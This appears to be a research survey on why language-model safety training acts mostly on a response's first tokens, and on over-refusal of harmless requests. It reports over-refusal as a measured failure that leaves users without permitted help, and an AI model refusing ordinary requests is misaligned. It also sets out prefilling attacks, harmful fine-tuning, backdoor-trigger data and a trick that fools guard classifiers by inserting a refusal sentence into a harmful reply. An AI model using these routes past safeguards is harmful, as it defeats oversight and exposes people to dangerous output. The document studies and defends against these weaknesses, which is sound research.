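### A refusal phrase in front of a base model

If the opening matters so much, supplying it should make even a model without safety training fairly safe. Qi and colleagues tested this on base models, which have learned to predict text but not to refuse. They supplied the first words of each response, let the base model write the rest, and had GPT-4 rate the result for harm from 1 to 5. They counted only a 5 as harmful.

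| First words of the response | Llama-2-7B base: harmful | Gemma-7B base: harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The safety-trained versions scored 0% and 2.1% without a supplied opening, so a five-word opening closed nearly the whole gap. The longer phrase probably worked better than the bare apology because almost anything can follow an apology, while "I cannot" commits the writer to declining. Base models can learn this from ordinary text, where people who start by declining a request rarely go on to fulfil it.

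A refusal opening is therefore enough to make most responses safe. The experiment does not show whether safety training also changed the model's behaviour later in a response.

### Comparing two models token by token

To find out, Qi and colleagues compared each safety-trained model with its base model at every position in a harmful answer. They had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to the 330 requests. Both models then read the same answer, and at each position k the researchers computed

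KL( π_trained(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ),

where x is the request, y₁…yₖ₋₁ is the answer so far, and the dot stands for every possible next token. If the trained model tended to break off a harmful answer after 30 tokens while the base model carried on, the divergence at that position would be large. For both Llama and Gemma, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

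This measurement is better evidence than the similar one in the previous section, where the trained policy had written the opening itself. Here a third model wrote the text, which a safety-trained model should not continue. Low divergence means the trained model predicted much the same continuation as the base model.

The pattern is not unique to safety. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work in which the differences between base and fine-tuned models faded as the text went on, so part of the pattern probably comes from fine-tuning in general.

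### Why the training data lead to this

Because a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, training can make a harmful answer unlikely by lowering the probability of only its first token. If safety training lowers that probability from 0.5 to 0.0005 and leaves the others unchanged, the whole answer becomes 1,000 times less likely. A test that counts harmful answers to harmful requests will show a large improvement, but the model would continue the answer as readily as before if the first token were supplied.

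The usual training data don't teach a model to start refusing after the first few words of a response. In supervised examples, the refusal directly follows the request. No human expert would write half of a dangerous answer and then decline mid-sentence, so the data contain no responses that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals.

Reinforcement learning could in principle fill the gap, because it trains on responses that the model writes itself. But once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful beginning for the reward model to penalize. The same problem arose with offline DPO and bold text.

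Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* why training also changes the later words of the refusal so little. They define autoregressive consistency as the property that, beyond some point in a response, the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, for any small ε. This means the base model can finish a refusal once it has the start of one.

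The training signal is larger when the model gives the correct token a lower probability. If that probability is p, the loss is −ln p, and its gradient with respect to the token's raw score has size 1 − p. The gradient therefore has size 0.95 when p = 0.05 and 0.01 when p = 0.99. Lyu and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind for the start of training and apply it to both supervised training and DPO.

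The measurements support a weaker version of the assumption. They used 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to the next token rose sharply after the first positions, but levelled off at around 0.5 rather than near 1. At 0.5, each later token still gives half the maximum gradient, and a refusal can run to hundreds of tokens.

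The uniformity of stock refusals probably contributes too, because the gradients for the same opening words add up across examples. The later wording varies with the request, so its gradients partly cancel. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers another explanation, that early tokens get stronger gradients because every later prediction depends on them.

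### How attacks get past the opening

Several kinds of attack that had looked unrelated all exploit shallow alignment. Prefilling attacks supply the beginning of the response. Others add text to the request that makes an agreeable opening more likely, or draw many varied samples until one does not begin with a refusal. Each method gets the model past the opening words where it would usually refuse, to a point where its predictions resemble those of the base model.

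Qi and colleagues started Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies with the opening tokens of a harmful answer and measured how often the model went on to give a harmful response. It did so in 42.1% of cases with five tokens, 51.5% with ten, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40.

Most of the increase in harmful responses came from the first five tokens, and the rate then levelled off. Even 40 tokens into a harmful answer, 43% of the responses did not get GPT-4's highest harm rating. Some of these may have been poor answers rather than refusals, but the result is consistent with training that acts mostly, though not entirely, on the opening.

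The same account helps explain why safety training is so easy to undo. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

The loss was highest on the first few tokens of these answers, because safety training had made those tokens unlikely. A token with probability 0.0005 has a loss of 7.6, compared with 0.69 for one with probability 0.5. The gradients were correspondingly large, and the model's predictions changed far more for the opening than for later text. Six updates changed how the 7-billion-parameter model starts a response, though they would hardly be enough to teach it new facts about dangerous subjects.

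### Training examples that recover partway through

If the data lack responses that start harmfully and then refuse, a developer can write some. Qi and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time, they trained the model to refuse immediately after the request. Otherwise, they placed the first k tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal, with k drawn uniformly from 1 to 100, and trained the model to produce the refusal from there. In these combined responses, the harmful answer breaks off abruptly and the text reads like a mistake, which is why neither human writers nor the model itself would have written them.

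Each batch also contained four harmless requests for every harmful one, with the model's own earlier answers as targets, to preserve its ordinary behaviour. The table gives the share of attacks that produced a harmful response from Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Attack | Original model | With recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 10 tokens supplied | 51.5% | 2.9% |
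| First 20 tokens supplied | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized addition to the request (HEx-PHI) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized addition to the request (AdvBench) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling (HEx-PHI) | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling (MaliciousInstruct) | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The training also made the model diverge more from the base model at later positions in the response. General quality fell only slightly, with the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%.

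The attacks in the first four rows closely resemble the training examples, since the supplied beginnings are all shorter than 100 tokens. The last four rows are more informative because the training data contained nothing like those attacks. Success rates fell there too, which supports the claim that the attacks share a cause. But optimized additions still succeeded in nearly a fifth of cases, and fine-tuning on harmful examples could undo the new training.

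This kind of recovery training works less well when the harmful beginning is longer. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B that had received it, and found that refusals fell to roughly 40% after 500 harmful tokens. At that depth, the Gemma model refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the test set, while the ordinary version of Gemma refused at most 1.3% of the time. Recovery training therefore helped a great deal, but it mostly made the models fail later in the response.

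Lyu and colleagues add that a model can drift into a harmful answer even after a long refusal. If so, counting the safe opening tokens misses part of the problem, because the model tends to continue whatever came just before. They propose finding the points in a response where the model is most likely to continue with harmful text, and training it to return to the refusal from there. A simple first version of this method made models more robust to this failure.

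### Limits on changes to the early tokens

A second repair leaves the alignment shallow and protects the part that matters. Qi and colleagues changed the fine-tuning loss so that each token's gradient has a weight of

wₜ = 2σ(−βₜ ln(π(yₜ) / π₀(yₜ))),

where π is the model during fine-tuning, π₀ is the model before it, and both probabilities are conditional on the request and the earlier tokens. The weight is 1 at the start, when the two models are the same. It shrinks as fine-tuning makes a token more likely than it used to be, and it shrinks faster when βₜ is large.

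β is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Suppose that fine-tuning has made a token 20 times as likely as before. If it is the third token, its weight is 0.005 and further training has almost no effect on it. If it is the fiftieth, its weight is 0.85 and training continues nearly as normal.

The next table gives the rate of harmful responses after fine-tuning with the ordinary loss and with the limits. Before fine-tuning, every rate was below 2%.

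| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2: ordinary | Llama-2: limited | Gemma: ordinary | Gemma: limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Harmful examples with a hidden trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
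| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

The last three rows involve no harmful data. Learning to summarize dialogues still raised Llama-2's harmful rate to 23.4% but hardly changed Gemma's. With the limits in place, both models learned the harmless tasks about as well as without them. The main exception was Llama-2's accuracy in mathematics, which reached 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

These results also support the original claim, since holding five tokens nearly fixed would not have preserved so much safety if safety depended on the whole response. As a defence, the method suits a company that fine-tunes models for its customers and controls the loss. It does not protect open models, because anyone with the weights can use the ordinary loss.

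*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) builds on this idea but chooses which tokens to protect by their identity rather than their position. It compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its base model on harmful questions and picks the 50 tokens on which the two models' confidence differs most.

### Repeating the start of the response

Zhang and colleagues' method, Any-Depth Alignment, uses the shallow training. In the conversations chat models read, a special marker opens the assistant's turn, and in safety training, refusals come straight after this marker. The method inserts the marker again partway through a response, for example every 100 tokens, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens on a side branch. If these contain a refusal, the response ends. Otherwise, the method discards the branch and the response continues.

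This worked well on models with good safety training. Without the method, Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens of a harmful answer. With it, the model refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the model could evidently still detect that the request and answer were harmful, but it rarely refused except at the start of a turn.

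A second version applies a linear classifier to the model's internal activations at the inserted marker, without using the side branch. The classifier, trained to separate harmful from harmless conversations, was more than 99.5% accurate on validation data. With it, refusal rates stayed near 100% after as many as 2,500 harmful tokens. The same kind of classifier did much worse on the activations at the last ordinary token of the response.

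The evaluation may make the untreated models look somewhat worse than they are. Zhang and colleagues counted a refusal only if the next 50 tokens contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot". This test depends on the same surface feature as the training, so a model that changed the subject or declined in unusual words would have counted as a failure.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) also keeps the safety decision early in the output but replaces the stock refusal phrase with an explicit assessment. The model writes an analysis of the conversation, then a decision, then an answer. The divergence between the trained and untrained models is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards.

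### Staged training

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) obtained stronger effects at later positions without writing any recovery examples. They used DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe responses but changed the reference model and the order of the data.

Kumar and colleagues first had to filter their two public sources, keeping only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the chosen responses were unsafe, because annotators had only marked the safer of two answers. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe.

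They then had the untrained model answer each prompt and measured whether its answer was closer in meaning to the safe response or the unsafe one. They counted a pair as easy if the answer was already close to the safe response. Training went through three stages from easy to hard, and they added harder pairs gradually within each stage. After each stage, the current policy became the new reference model, whereas ordinary DPO keeps the same reference model throughout.

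To measure depth, Kumar and colleagues computed the suppression at each position t of 200 unsafe responses,

δ(t) = ln π_before(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − ln π_after(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁),

which is positive if training made the unsafe token less likely. Summed over positions, suppression was about three times as large as with ordinary DPO. Between positions 20 and 100, the average rose from 3.3 to 9.0. An average of 3.3 means that a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 means about 8,100 times.

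Kumar and colleagues describe this as deeper alignment, which fits the amount of suppression better than its distribution across tokens. Suppression grew by a factor of 2.7 at positions 20 to 100, slightly less than it did overall, so it increased by a similar factor throughout and did not shift towards later tokens. Part of the growth may come from the changing reference model. DPO penalises distance from the reference, so a policy whose reference moves twice can end up much further from where it began.

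Suppressing a token doesn't guarantee a refusal, because the probability can shift to another word that continues the same harmful answer. Attack results are therefore a better guide to whether a model will refuse. Staged training produced three times as much suppression as ordinary DPO, and it roughly halved the success rate of attacks that supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, from an average of 45% to 23% across three models. The staged models almost never refused the requests in XSTest, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones.

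All three models had 8 or 9 billion parameters. Kumar and colleagues started from versions with the original safety training removed and trained only a small set of added weights. It is unknown whether staged training would have the same effect in a full training run on a much larger model.

### How far the finding holds for current models

The weakness Qi and colleagues described is still widespread in open-weight models. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) obtained harmful responses from all 50 models they tested by controlling the start of the response, although some reasoning models were more resistant.

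The evidence for closed models is less clear because outsiders can't make the per-token comparison, which requires the next-token probabilities of both the trained model and its base model. They have to rely on the model's behaviour instead. The result for Claude Sonnet 4 suggests that its protection extended beyond the first few tokens but was mostly gone by 100 tokens.

Outsiders can no longer repeat that test in the most direct way on newer Claude models. Claude Opus 4.6 does not support prefilled responses, according to Anthropic's release notes for February 2026. The notes do not include a reason. The change removes one way for customers to misuse the model, but it does not show how the model would behave if it had already begun a harmful answer.

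Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports better results than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, but "a few minor regressions" in susceptibility to prefilling and to harmful system prompts. A release can evidently improve alignment in general without making the model more resistant to prefilling.

In a December 2025 post on protecting users' well-being, Anthropic described a related test in which Claude has to continue real conversations about self-harm that have already become worrying. Anthropic says this is hard because the model treats the earlier replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them. Lyu and colleagues explain what happens within a single response in much the same way.

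Stock openings matter less in recent models. In transcripts from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model declines with sentences like "I need to stop here because what you're describing has shifted significantly", then lists what has changed since the first request. A search for "I cannot" would miss such a refusal. But these refusals all come at the start of a new turn, where a model with shallow alignment can also refuse.

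## Stock refusal sentences and the refusal of harmless requests

Kim and Kim asked two versions of Llama-3.1-8B how to blow up a house and how to blow up a balloon. The first version, trained on refusals that open with a stock apology, apologized in reply to both questions and advised caution when handling balloons. The second, trained on the same refusals without the apology, warned that blowing up a house is illegal and dangerous but gave step-by-step instructions for the balloon.

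*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures such false refusals with 250 harmless questions that share vocabulary with harmful ones, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), some use figures of speech, and others ask about definitions, historical events or violence in video games. It also includes 200 harmful questions, most of them made by slightly editing the harmless ones. For example, a question about killing a Python process becomes one about killing a person, and a model that refuses whenever "kill" appears would wrongly refuse the first.

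Human annotators labeled each response as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, such as first declining and then helping. A system prompt is the standing instructions that come before the conversation.

| Model | Harmless: full refusal | Harmless: partial | Harmful: full refusal | Harmful: partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
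| Llama-2-70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% | 12.5% |
| Mistral-7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% | 2% |

With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in a safe context. When asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, it refused to help with killing "whether in a video game or in real life", so it evidently refused despite detecting the context.

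Röttger and colleagues attribute these failures to lexical overfitting, meaning the models are too sensitive to certain words. They suggest that "killing" mostly appeared in harmful requests during Llama 2's safety training, but they couldn't check this because Meta has not published the data. Removing the system prompt cut full refusals from 38% to 14% without changing the model's weights, so training data can't be the whole explanation.

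XSTest contains only single English questions, and a good score on it doesn't rule out false refusals elsewhere. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested a more realistic task, rewriting hate speech so that it is no longer hateful. Nine models refused between 3% and 32% of these requests, which necessarily contain offensive text.

### Separating the refusal from the reasons

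Kim and Kim tested whether the responses in safety data contribute to the refusal of harmless requests. They trained four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. Another language model rewrote the refusals into several versions, and the rest of the training stayed the same. The usual version has a refusal statement followed by a rationale, as do 89% of the responses in the dataset they drew on.

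The table gives the share of XSTest's harmless questions that each model answered after training.

| Refusals in the training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 39% | 49% | 44% | 37% |
| Statement in the middle of the rationale | 58% | 57% | 56% | 61% |
| Statement at the end | 60% | 60% | 54% | 61% |
| Statement only | 48% | 56% | 50% | 31% |
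| Rationale only | 71% | 75% | 68% | 65% |
| Rationale only, generic | 66% | 69% | 60% | 60% |
| Rationale only, request-specific | 80% | 83% | 72% | 72% |

Removing the statement raised Llama's compliance on XSTest from 39% to 71%. On OKTest, another set of harmless questions with alarming words, compliance rose from 41% to 60%. Moving the statement to the end raised XSTest compliance to 60%, which fits the earlier finding that a refusal depends heavily on its first few words.

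The last two rows differ in whether the rationale names the requested act. For example, a request-specific rationale is that counterfeiting money is illegal, while a generic one is that "this kind of behavior" is illegal. A model has to use the content of the request to produce the specific rationale, but it can produce the generic one, like the stock apology, without identifying what the user asked for.

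Length doesn't explain the difference. Kim and Kim cut each rationale to its first sentence, which made it about as long as a refusal statement, and Llama still answered 74% of the harmless questions. Asking the models to think step by step also made little difference. With that instruction, Llama answered 41% after training on statements with rationales and 72% after training on rationales alone. Training a model to reason has a larger effect, but *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) argues that this kind of reinforcement learning reduces the conflict between safety and false refusals without removing the underlying problem.

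### The effect on safety

A model can avoid false refusals by answering everything, so the gain matters only if the model still declines harmful requests. The next table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests when trained with and without the statement. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain direct requests. The last column averages four benchmarks that include jailbreaks and other adversarial wording.

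| Model | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | Four adversarial benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% → 2% | 2% → 6% | 21% → 20% |
| Mistral-7B | 1% → 4% | 0% → 6% | 16% → 15% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1% → 0% | 3% → 3% | 14% → 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2% → 3% | 2% → 3% | 16% → 15% |

Safety was about the same on the adversarial benchmarks, but Llama and Mistral complied with slightly more of the direct requests in MaliciousInstruct. Llama's increase was only four of the set's 100 requests. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, Llama's compliance rose from 0% to 2%, and Mistral's did not rise. Request-specific rationales did best on harmless questions but probably reduced safety slightly, with 5% to 8% compliance on MaliciousInstruct under the original judge.

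The original judge, Llama-3.3-70B, counted any attempt to supply the information requested in a harmful question as compliance. But it counted any apology or disclaimer in response to a harmless question as a refusal, even if a useful answer followed. In one example, a model's answer counts as a refusal because it starts with an apology for having no physical abilities, although it then gives tips on shooting a goal in football.

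The second criterion could exaggerate the effect of the stock sentence, since a model trained to apologize may apologize and then help. For the Llama model trained on rationales alone, human readers judged 74% of the XSTest answers compliant, close to the judge's 71%. The looser criterion gave 81%. Kim and Kim report no such comparison for the models trained with the stock sentence, so the size of the gap under the looser criterion is unknown.

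The training set was also very small, with only 256 safety examples. With 2,048, Llama answered 70% of the harmless questions after training on rationales alone and 35% after training with the statement. The gap narrowed somewhat for Gemma and Qwen but remained large. There was also a gap for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which answered 75% after training on rationales alone and 50% after training with the statement.

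Full training pipelines differ from this experiment in more than the number of examples, since they usually include preference training. Meta's instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B answers 85% of XSTest's harmless questions, more than any of Kim and Kim's versions, and complies with 7% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 4% of those in MaliciousInstruct. Its training data isn't public, so it's unclear whether Meta avoided stock refusals or offset their effect in some other way.

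### How a fixed sentence becomes tied to a word

Kim and Kim tested whether the harm comes from the meaning of "I'm sorry, but I can't" by putting "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale instead. Llama's compliance on XSTest fell from 71% to 44%, nearly as low as with the apology. Asked how to fix a cracked pipe, this model thanked the user, warned that pipes can be dangerous and recommended a plumber. The phrase has nothing to do with refusing, but it appeared in the safety examples and could mark them just as an apology does.

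Varying the refusal sentence helped less consistently. Replacing the fixed refusal statements with 15 different ones raised compliance on XSTest from 39% to 55% for Llama and from 49% to 63% for Mistral, but Gemma stayed at 44%. Mistral also became less safe, complying with 10% of the harmful requests in AdvBench.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, also link false refusals to repetitive safety data. They found that two-word diversity, which is low when the same word pairs recur often, was about 0.048 for safety data and 0.205 for general instructions.

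To find out which words in a question mattered, Kim and Kim blanked out one word at a time and measured how the model's uncertainty about its first output token changed. They inspected the results for 79 XSTest questions. After training with the statement, Llama responded mainly to alarming words in 48 questions and to words that carried the meaning in seven. After training on rationales alone, it responded to words that carried the meaning in 78.

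In a further experiment, Kim and Kim added the refusal statement only to training responses whose request contained a single chosen keyword ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot"). When the keyword was "shoot", Llama's compliance with harmless questions containing "shoot" fell from 88% to 72%. When one of the other keywords was used, compliance with these questions stayed at 88% or 90%.

The result for "money" is less convincing. Compliance fell from 60% to 36% when "money" had the statement, but it also fell to 42% when any other keyword did. Only six points of the drop, or three questions out of 50, are specific to the word. Still, compliance was lowest for the targeted word in all five cases.

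### Harmless fragments of harmful requests

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) look for the cause of harmless requests being refused in the training prompts. Harmful requests usually contain a good deal of harmless material. For example, someone who asks for help making a fake testimonial video also mentions making a video, endorsing a product and wanting help. Safety training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model can learn to refuse in response to any part of it, including the harmless parts, which Xue and colleagues call refusal triggers.

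To extract them, they had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training prompt and rewrite the prompt to keep those events but remove the harmful intent. They then gave GPT-4o the rewritten prompt and repeated the process if the model didn't agree to help. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents legally.

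GPT-4o then rephrased each trigger at three levels. At the first, it changed the words but kept all the people, objects and actions. At the second, it could drop one of these elements, and at the third, it could drop any number, which reduced the filing-cabinet example to a question about safely obtaining documents from an office.

Xue and colleagues tested these prompts on an "uncensored" version of Llama-3-8B before and after safety training. The middle column gives refusal rates after training on harmful requests alone. The last column gives the rates when training also included harmless examples, which had 80% of the weight in the loss.

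| Prompt | Before safety training | Harmful requests only | With harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal trigger | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Same content, different words | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Up to one element dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Any number dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

A model trained only to refuse will refuse almost anything, so the middle column provides little evidence about what triggers refusals. In the last column, refusals fall as the prompts lose content, but rewording alone makes almost no difference, so the model was not matching exact phrases. It seems to have associated refusal with the subject matter of the harmful prompts, and "lexical overfitting" is not quite the right term for that.

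Prompts at the third level are also vaguer and may sound more innocent. In a parallel experiment, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 66.9% of the triggers and 31.7% of the third-level prompts after the extra training. Before that training, it had already refused 22.2% and 3.2% of them, respectively, so some of the drop must come from the prompts themselves. The uncensored model refused few prompts at any level before training, so its results are more informative.

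Changing the training data gave stronger evidence. Xue and colleagues paired the triggers with helpful answers and used these 248 examples as the harmless part of the training data, in place of about 22,000 general instructions. The uncensored model then refused 21.1% of ordinary requests from the Koala dataset, down from 57.2%. When they used the second-level rewrites instead, the model refused 54.6%, and with the third-level rewrites it refused 60.3%. Harmless examples evidently helped most when they closely resembled the harmful ones.

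As a tradeoff, compliance with harmful requests rose somewhat, from 1.4% to 8.0% on one benchmark. The paper's text reports fewer false refusals than the starting model made, but its figures for the uncensored Llama model are higher on all five harmless test sets. On Koala, the starting model had refused only 5% of requests.

These refusal rates come from searching responses for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so a helpful answer can be counted as a refusal. Röttger and colleagues found that GPT-4's advice on disposing of a dead hamster was counted as a refusal because it opened with "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster".

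*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies a similar remedy to a guard model. The model's training data includes 155,769 harmless counterparts to harmful prompts. Each counterpart keeps the topic and sensitive vocabulary of the original and changes only the intent.

### The form of the response and the wording of the prompt

Kim and Kim reduced false refusals by changing only the responses, and Xue and colleagues did so by changing only the harmless prompts, so the two explanations are compatible. For a model to learn a shortcut from "kill" to an apology, the word must be associated with refusal in the training data, and the model must be able to give the apology without using the rest of the prompt. The keyword experiment shows both conditions, because the same stock sentence lowered compliance most for the word it accompanied.

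Neither explanation accounts for all false refusals. Llama still failed to answer 29% of XSTest's harmless questions after training on rationales alone, and the uncensored model trained on triggers still refused 59% of a difficult set of harmless prompts from OR-Bench. An experiment that combined request-specific rationales with trigger-based harmless examples would show whether the combination reduces false refusals more than either method alone. It would need a judge that recognizes refusals that contain no stock phrase, since the search Xue and colleagues used would miss many refusals from a model trained on rationales.

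In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested the effect of wording directly by changing one word in a prompt and leaving the request the same. They used harmless OR-Bench prompts that eight open models had refused. Replacing one carefully chosen word with a synonym lowered refusal rates by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that had little effect on the model's internal refusal signal changed refusal rates by at most two points.

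This seems to conflict with the finding that rewording a refusal trigger had almost no effect. But GPT-4o had already removed the openly harmful wording from those triggers, whereas Zhang and colleagues replaced the word most likely to cause a refusal. Alarming words and harmless subject matter can both lead to refusals, and swapping in a synonym removes only the alarming word. Zhang and colleagues also note that their experiments don't show that safety training caused this sensitivity to wording.

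### Trigger words in safety test sets

If harmful test prompts nearly always contain alarming words, a model that responds only to those words will look safe. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) audited AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests. The most common phrases included "steal sensitive information", "commit identity theft" and "without getting caught". They argue that real attackers rarely state their intentions so openly. This is plausible, but their audit didn't compare the prompts' wording with that of real attacks.

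Golchin and Wetter's count of near-duplicates is firmer evidence of a problem. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts had a near-duplicate. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of grade-school math problems. HarmBench was much better, with 16% duplicated at that threshold. A model's score on AdvBench therefore depends on far fewer than 520 distinct requests. Golchin and Wetter also found that models refused far fewer requests once the overt wording was removed.

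Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, ran a test much like the hypothesis-only test for language inference. They trained a simple classifier on counts of words and short phrases to separate harmful test sets from ordinary prompts. Its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and mostly above 95%. A high score on such a comparison therefore requires no understanding of intent. This doesn't prove that the datasets are flawed, because requests about bombs and requests about recipes should contain different words.

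Wang and colleagues then examined probes, small classifiers that detect harmful prompts from a language model's internal activations. The probes were over 98% accurate on data like their training data but wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless questions. They also responded to sentence patterns. When GPT-4o replaced the harmful content but kept the grammar, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread", the probes labelled most of the new prompts harmful. Accuracy recovered to 83–100% when GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content.

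These audits also limit what Kim and Kim's safety results can show. One of their two tests of direct requests was AdvBench, where alarming words nearly always accompany harmful intent. A model could therefore have low compliance on AdvBench because it recognizes either harm or just the vocabulary. XSTest can be used to distinguish these explanations when harmless requests contain alarming words, but it has few harmful requests in ordinary words.

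## Safety classifiers that take a refusal phrase as proof of safety

A guard model can pass a harmful response because the response contains a refusal. An opening refusal affects what a model writes next, but a guard reads the finished response, where the refusal doesn't change the instructions that follow it. Some responses decline and then help, and the XSTest annotators counted these as partial refusals.

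### Refusals and labels in the training data

Feng and colleagues audited WildGuardMix, the training data for the guard WildGuard, and GR-Train, the training data for GuardReasoner, a pair of guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Both datasets label each response as a refusal or compliance, and separately as harmful or unharmful. The table shows the counts for responses to harmful prompts.

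| Response | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance, unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

In WildGuardMix, every refusal is labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.6%) are labeled "harmful". Labeling every refusal "unharmful" and every other response "harmful" would be correct for 89% of the WildGuardMix responses and 93% of those in GR-Train. Labeling every response "unharmful" would be correct for 61% and 52%.

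This pattern arises when the unharmful responses come from a safety-trained model and the harmful ones from a model without safety training. The safety-trained model usually declines and stops, while the other usually complies without apologizing. Neither often apologizes and then gives dangerous instructions, so the data contain almost no harmful responses that include a refusal phrase.

The zero in the table may overstate the imbalance somewhat. It counts responses labeled "refusal", and an annotator might reasonably label a response as compliance if it declines and then helps. So some of the 8,341 harmful responses could contain a refusal sentence.

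Aegis2, a third dataset, has more varied safe responses. Its developers added 5,200 synthetic ones that refuse directly, offer other help, explain the possible harm or steer the conversation elsewhere.

### Adding a refusal to a harmful response

To test whether guards rely on refusal phrases, Feng and colleagues took harmful responses from existing test sets and added one sentence to each, leaving the prompt and the original response unchanged. They used three refusal sentences based on common wording in WildGuardMix. As controls, they used three sentences that contained no refusal: an introduction to the requested information, a remark that the topic raises safety considerations, and an unrelated fact.

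They measured the detection failure rate,

failure rate = (harmful responses that the guard caught before the change and passed after it) / (all harmful responses in the test set).

A response counts as a failure if at least one of the three sentences reverses the guard's verdict. The control also allows three attempts, so its rate is comparable to the failure rate. The failure rate can't exceed the guard's recall, which is the share of harmful responses it initially caught.

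The next table gives results for nine guards from six families on WildGuardTest, which has 282 harmful responses. The added sentence comes at the start of the response.

| Guard | Training data | Recall before | Failures: refusals | Failures: controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 67.4% | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 74.1% | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 75.5% | 15.96% | 5.67% |
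| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 71.3% | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Based on Aegis2 | 64.9% | 4.93% | 3.55% |
| LlamaGuard3-1B | Undisclosed | 64.2% | 18.09% | 4.61% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | Undisclosed | 62.4% | 6.38% | 4.26% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | Undisclosed | 76.6% | 8.87% | 4.96% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Undisclosed | 81.2% | 6.03% | 3.90% |

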